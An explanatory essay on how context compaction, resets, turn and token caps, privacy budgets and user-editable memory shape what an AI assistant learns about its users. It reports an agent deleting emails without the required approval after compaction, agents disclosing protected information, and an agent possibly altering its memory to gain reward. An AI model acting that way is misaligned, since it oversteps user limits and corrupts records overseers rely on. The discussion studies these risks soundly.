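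Wang and colleagues found even heavier losses. On average, the methods they tested kept only 17% of the standing instructions the researchers had inserted. In a separate test, an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. It deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction, and in none before. The inserted instructions may have been unusually easy to lose, because many of the long conversations were separate chats joined together. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

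Nobody appears to have measured whether personal facts survive compaction better than rules in the same conversations. The closest evidence favours personal facts. In Wang and colleagues' test, summaries kept up to 36% of preferences, among the highest rates for any type of instruction, and most often lost rules about how to carry out a task. But those preferences were instructions, not facts such as where someone works. The preferences that Dennis and colleagues studied also included some rules, such as asking before a destructive operation.

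Habits may survive compaction better than rules because a user may state a rule once but show a habit every day, and Wang and colleagues found that repeating an instruction made it more likely to survive. If so, compaction could preserve what the assistant knows about the engineer but delete the limits she set on how the assistant could use it. For example, she might ask it never to mention her supplier's problems to colleagues, and the summary could keep the problems but omit the request. Short records can also keep a preference that a user has asked an assistant to forget.

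Developers can protect rules by storing them outside the summary. Chen's software copied each rule back into the context word for word after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in the main tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any standing instructions to a list, which kept over 90% of them. Because the list is also a compact record of what the user wants, keeping it can make the assistant's model of the user last longer as well as making the assistant more obedient.

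A summary may also present the assistant's guesses about the engineer as facts. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which compares compaction methods in a coding agent, notes that software can label statements in a summary as earlier claims rather than verified facts, though methods differ in how much such guidance they give.

### Clearing old tool results

Once the context passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's context editing replaces an agent's oldest tool results, such as file contents or web searches, with placeholders. By default, it keeps the three most recent results. The user's messages and the assistant's replies stay in place.

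For the design assistant, this means losing old simulation results and catalogue pages while keeping the engineer's corrections. It can also lengthen the record of her behaviour. If her conversation adds 20,000 tokens a day and tools add another 80,000, a million-token window fills in ten days, but it can hold close to fifty days of her conversation if the software clears nearly all the tool results.

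Clearing does remove personal information that came from a tool, for instance if the assistant opened her calendar or email. But the assistant's replies may repeat what it found there. Anthropic's memory tool can be combined with context editing. Claude then receives a warning before the clearing starts and can save important information to a file.

### A test for the end of an episode

An agent can recover text that has left its context. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that software can record every message and give the agent a tool for reading the record selectively, so details missing from a summary remain available. Agents often store the full transcript anyway, according to Tirmazi and colleagues.

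Reloading saved history at the start of a session joins episodes that look separate. Claude Code, for example, automatically loads a file of its own notes. This file takes up 680 tokens in the sample session in Anthropic's *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する*, a Japanese guide to Claude Code's context window.

A hard reset has to cut off all these routes. The next request contains only the new message and the standing instructions that every user's request includes. The software loads no summary, notes or changed weights from earlier, and the assistant has no tool that can reach the old transcript. The assistant then knows only what the new message reveals about the engineer and whatever it learned in training.

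An argument in *KVMem* (2026), a paper on managing very long contexts, suggests how to test for this. If two different histories produce the same summary, a model that sees only the summary can't tell them apart. Let s(h) be everything the software makes available from history h, x the next request and y the answer. The episode has ended if, for every pair of histories h and h′, every request x and every answer y,

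p(y | x, s(h)) = p(y | x, s(h′))

A hard reset passes because s(h) is the same for every history. Compaction fails if any difference between two summaries would change the answer to some request. The request has to be the same for both histories because, if the engineer mentions welds again in a new chat, the assistant learns about them from the new message.

A developer could test whether an episode has ended by inventing two histories that are identical except that the user rejects welds in one. After the software has processed each history, the developer asks it to design the same bracket a few hundred times and counts the welded designs. A clear difference between the counts shows that the episode is still going. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it has ended, since a different request might have revealed one.

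Inspecting what the software sends to the model is more conclusive. If the new request is identical after both histories, and the model has the same weights and no access to stored records, earlier inputs can no longer change its outputs, so the episode has ended.

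## How short would an episode have to be?

None of the designs that rely on resets includes a maximum episode length. A developer can work one out by naming a fact the design assistant must not learn, estimating how much each request reveals about it, and calculating how many requests the assistant can handle before it learns the fact.

### Solving for the number of requests

Take the earlier example, in which one engineer in ten used to work in the defence industry and each request multiplies the odds by 1.2. The developer wants the assistant's probability that this engineer did so to stay under 20%. If p is the starting probability, q is the limit and r is the ratio by which one request multiplies the odds, the number of requests per episode is

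k = ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ] / ln r

rounded down. The odds may rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and ln 2.25 / ln 1.2 is about 4.4, so the assistant has to reset after four requests. The probability then peaks at 18.7%, and a fifth request would take it to 21.7%. At forty requests a day, the engineer would start afresh ten times.

| Each request multiplies the odds by | Requests that keep the probability under 20% | Requests that keep it under 50% |
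|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16 | 45 |
| 1.1 | 8 | 23 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

In an earlier example, a single rejected weld tripled the odds, which would raise a 10% probability to 25%. When one request can exceed the limit, even resetting after every request is not enough, and the developer has to change what the request contains.

The ratio in this formula should be the highest that any request is likely to have, so that the limit also protects users who reveal more than usual early on. If only some requests mention a military standard, the odds for a former defence engineer typically take about 110 requests to become even. A developer who planned for that typical case would allow long episodes, but an engineer who happened to mention a standard in her first five requests would pass the 20% limit the same morning.

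Episodes can be longer when requests are correlated. If only the first of five requests about each part adds evidence, the limit becomes four parts, or twenty requests, and two episodes cover the engineer's day. This is a good reason to end an episode when a task ends instead of after a fixed number of requests.

The same method applies to what she fails to check, which is the fact that matters most for audits. Suppose 30% of engineers tend to overlook fatigue life. They ask about it in one review in ten, while other engineers ask in three in ten. Each review that doesn't mention fatigue life multiplies the odds that she tends to overlook it by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. To keep the probability under 50%, the assistant can see at most three such reviews.

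These ratios are invented, and nobody appears to have measured real ones for engineering requests. A developer could measure them by recruiting engineers, testing what each one overlooks, and then giving the assistant one, two, four and eight of each person's reviews to see when its guesses improve. The developer should ask the model for its guesses directly, since models can infer facts they don't use unprompted, and would have to repeat the test for every new model.

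### Budgets that track each request

A fixed k treats every request alike, although a question about thread sizes reveals less than a complaint about a former employer. Differential privacy, which limits what published statistics reveal about any one person, offers more flexible tools. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two of them. An odometer keeps a running total of the privacy lost. A filter, as *DDUO* (2021) explains, halts the calculation if that loss would exceed a limit set by the analyst.

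*Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) defines an odometer that measures what an observer has actually learned:

ε = log( highest probability of the answers so far / lowest probability of the answers so far )

Each probability is conditional on a different possible truth about the person, and the formula uses the highest and lowest. The defence example has only two possibilities, so four requests that each favour defence give 4 × ln 1.2, or 0.73. A limit of ln 2.25, or 0.81, rules out a fifth such request but allows any number of neutral ones. The reading can also fall when new evidence favours the other possibility.

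Software can calculate ε exactly when it adds random noise to the answers itself, because it then knows the probabilities. Nobody knows how likely each kind of engineer is to write "no, thicker than that", so a chat service has to use a rough score. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes one that gives each type of personal detail a weight and raises the weight as other types appear:

score = Σ w × (1 + α × number of other types seen)

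A name has a weight of 0.6, a location 0.5, an employer 0.3 and a salary 0.6. If α is 0.2, a name and a city score 1.32, adding an employer raises the score to 1.96, and adding a salary raises it to 3.2. Once the score reaches a threshold, which Panjwani set between 1.5 and 2.5, the software replaces the real details throughout the history with invented ones. It then puts the real ones back in the reply, so the user sees no difference.

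Panjwani tested this on only four invented conversations. The score also counts only recognisable details such as names and salaries, so a hundred remarks about wall thickness would score zero.

### Why tokens and turns are poor measures

Software can count tokens easily, but the count is a poor measure of leakage. A thousand algebra problems of 100 tokens each total 100,000 tokens and may reveal little more than what their author is studying. One page of a diary takes a few hundred tokens and can reveal an employer, an illness and an estranged brother. A cap of 2,000 tokens, or four of the engineer's short exchanges, would exclude most of the algebra but allow several pages of the diary.

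The number of turns, each a user's message and the reply to it, is not much better. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues simulated 240 conversations between a chatbot and users based on respondents to a US health survey. The users sent 12 messages on average. From one conversation, another model correctly inferred 33% of a user's 21 attributes with one guess each, and 41% with up to three. The number of messages explained about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model could infer, and about 6% in real counselling transcripts. This compares different conversations, and people who have brief ones may get to the point sooner, so it doesn't show what would happen if software cut each conversation short.

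*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of AI agents working together, did follow the same runs over time. Across 970 runs of up to 20 steps, agents made 311 first-time disclosures of protected information. Of these, 188 came between the first step and the third, and only 88 came after the fifth. Stopping every run after five steps would have prevented 28% of them, while stopping after one would have prevented about 94%. Giving away secrets is different from working out someone's habits, but a moderate cap on episode length would fail in either case when so much happens in the first few steps.

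How much a cap helps also depends on the model. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that two reasoning models leaked more private information as conversations between agents grew longer, while Llama-3.1-8B leaked very little at any length.

### Microsoft's five-turn limit

Microsoft once limited a popular product to very short episodes. In February 2023 it released a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

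Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* then announced a limit of five turns per chat and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, lists the limit among the company's measures against harm, under the heading "Limiting conversational drift".

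Users wanted longer chats back. Five days after setting the limit, Microsoft raised it to six turns and, in *The new Bing and Edge*, attributed the original problem to "a handful of cases". By 1 June the limit was 30 turns per chat and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). That September, Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quoted Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin as writing that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit by then mostly slowed down bots and reminded people to start a new conversation.

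In May 2023, Microsoft also announced that users would soon be able to return to old chats, and that it was exploring ways to bring context from one chat into the next. When it raised the limit to 30, its *Bing Preview Release Notes* told users that they could reopen and continue chats that had hit the old limit.

Microsoft capped chat length to control the chatbot's tone, and limiting what it learned about users was a side effect. In the defence example, a cap of five turns would keep the probability below 22%, while a cap of thirty would let it reach 96%. A company can safely lift a cap meant to control tone once its model copes with long chats, but that is no reason to lift one meant to limit learning, since a better model would probably infer more from thirty turns than the old one did.

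### What the other limits cost

Developers can shorten the episode or change what enters it. The table shows what the assistant can still learn under each approach and how far anyone has tested that approach.

| Approach | What the assistant can still learn | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every task | Whatever one task reveals | Users repeat their preferences | Tested with simulated users |
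| Cap on turns | Whatever a few requests reveal | Interrupts long tasks | Used in Bing, to control tone |
| Cap on tokens | Anything short and revealing | Keeps out long documents | No direct test of its effect on leakage |
| Running budget | Anything the score doesn't count | Needs a good score | Tested on four invented conversations |
| Rewriting requests | What the task itself reveals | Loses some useful detail | Tested on real prompts and invented tasks |
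| Passing on relevant history | Habits in similar tasks | Can leave out corrections | Tested on benchmarks and simulated users |

**A reset after every task** makes answers less consistent with what the user said before. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, 300 simulated users each had 80 sessions with an assistant that started every session with a fresh context. Some assistants received summaries of the earlier sessions. The summaries made answers somewhat more helpful and had a larger effect on how consistent they were with earlier sessions.

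The software also has to recognise when a task is over and clear the context, because changing the subject doesn't remove what the user said earlier. In *PrivDrift* (2026), users revealed a secret and then moved on to unrelated topics in the same conversation. Later prompts recovered the secret in 39% to 55% of dialogues, depending on the model.

Drexler's layered interface was meant to **rewrite requests** into a standard technical form. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail a request can lose before the answer gets worse. Their software could delete each detail, make it vaguer (such as "a city in the U.S." for New York) or keep it. It started with the most private version of a message and moved towards the original until a judge found the answer as good as the one the original received.

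With GPT-5, the software could delete 85.7% of the personal details in real chat messages and had to keep only 5.7% unchanged. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it could delete only 19.3%. Encouragingly, this suggests that stronger models need fewer personal details to do the same job. But the method has to send the original message to the model for comparison, so it measures how much could be removed and doesn't itself protect users' privacy. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details they could do without, the models often kept vague versions of details they could have deleted.

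*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for AI agents. Software on the user's computer turns each file into a short standard entry listing its type, rough age, sensitivity and what an agent could do with it. A model in the cloud plans the work from these entries, and the local software carries out the plan on the real files. On 60 invented tasks, no sensitive items reached the cloud, and plans by the model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.808 out of 1, compared with 0.843 when it saw everything. Deleting recognisable private details instead produced better plans, at 0.887, but let 16.5% of the sensitive items through.

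PlanTwin also gives each file a disclosure budget. Revealing a file's type uses 0.5 points, and revealing a link to another file uses 3, because links make a file easier to identify. Yu and colleagues present this budget as a practical rule without a mathematical guarantee, and they warn that the pattern of links can still reveal the kind of project.

The engineer might fill in a standard form with the pressure, the fluid, the permitted manufacturing methods and the minimum fatigue life. The AI would then not see her spelling, tone or complaints about the supplier. If the form required a fatigue life for every part, the AI also wouldn't learn that she tends to forget it. Her corrections to a finished design are harder to standardise, and they reveal the most about how she checks.

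**Passing on only relevant history** works well for quality. In Hayashi and Shin's test, 5% of a history was nearly as useful as all of it. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, memory also added least to leakage when the software retrieved only relevant records. For audits, though, selecting by relevance passes on the wrong material, because the engineer's reviews of similar parts are also the best evidence of which flaws she misses.

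### The case for long episodes

Large projects need continuity. A pump has dozens of parts that have to fit together, and an assistant that forgot the flange after four requests could put the bolt holes in the wrong place. Some of this continuity doesn't require a record of the engineer. A project file with the current dimensions, loads and materials could carry the design from one episode to the next without the conversation that produced it. But the file would omit her reasons, and an assistant that knows why she rejected a casting is less likely to propose a similar one.

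Frequent resets can also make people disclose more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, assistants without memory asked open questions about users' personal attributes in 14.2% of replies, compared with 10.7% for assistants with memory, and their users wrote more per session. With one of the four models, the accumulated records revealed more about users when the assistant had no memory, for about the first half of the 80 sessions.

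By the later sessions, memory led to more leakage with every model. Assistants that had summaries mentioned facts from earlier sessions, and users confirmed them or added details. These results describe the record of all sessions, which a company might keep whether or not its assistant can read it. They don't measure what a freshly reset model could infer.

A reset can't hide from the model itself what the user repeats in every episode. If the engineer starts each episode by pasting in a note that she works in millimetres and won't accept welds, the assistant learns both facts every time. But she has no reason to mention that she overlooks fatigue life, and probably doesn't know it. Resets therefore conceal her blind spots much more than her stated preferences, and the blind spots are the greater danger in an audit.

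### Memory that users can read and delete

Developers could give people control over an AI's memory instead of shortening it. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) takes this approach to agents that remember events they took part in. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, expects such memory to become widespread. He doubts that long context windows will make it unnecessary, because rereading an entire history at every step is inefficient, agents may eventually run for decades, and models do worse with very long inputs.

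DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People can interpret the memories, for example by reading them or asking questions about them.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Software can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. Agents cannot edit their memories after creating them.

The last principle protects the record's accuracy. If an agent's reward depended on the performance it reported from memory, it could get more reward by altering the memory than by working better. DeChant also thinks people could use a trustworthy record to check what an agent had done while nobody was watching. He proposed these principles as a guide for research and did not test them.

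They work well for facts that the assistant writes down. The engineer could find the entry "usual supplier cannot hold tight tolerances" and delete it. But suppose the memory contains forty of her design reviews, all accurate, and none of them records that she overlooks fatigue life. The model can infer this each time it reads the reviews, without storing it. She could only delete the reviews themselves, and she would first have to notice that she overlooks fatigue life.

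She could ask the assistant to list what it infers about her. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) similarly had models write out inferences from up to 100 of each ChatGPT user's recent conversations, then asked the users what control they wanted over those inferences. The list could show her a pattern she hadn't noticed. But it may differ from what the model infers when it designs her next bracket, and if the service saves the list, it becomes a written profile.

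Guesses can also enter the memory as facts. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, summaries included values that the assistant had introduced and the user hadn't corrected, even though the instructions were to record only what the user said. DeChant's ban on editing wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake happens when the assistant creates the memory.

A user who corrects a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and refusing to discuss a subject can be revealing too. When simulated users declined to talk about their health insurance, the model's next guess tended to be that they had none, whether or not that was true. Software should therefore remove a deleted memory without telling the assistant, so that the assistant doesn't draw conclusions from the deletion.

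DeChant's third principle is the most useful for unwritten inferences. If memories are separate from the model, software can choose which kinds to load. It could give the assistant the preferences the engineer has read and approved, but no more than three of her past reviews at once. The assistant would still know about the millimetres and the welds, but it would have much less evidence of what she fails to check. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.
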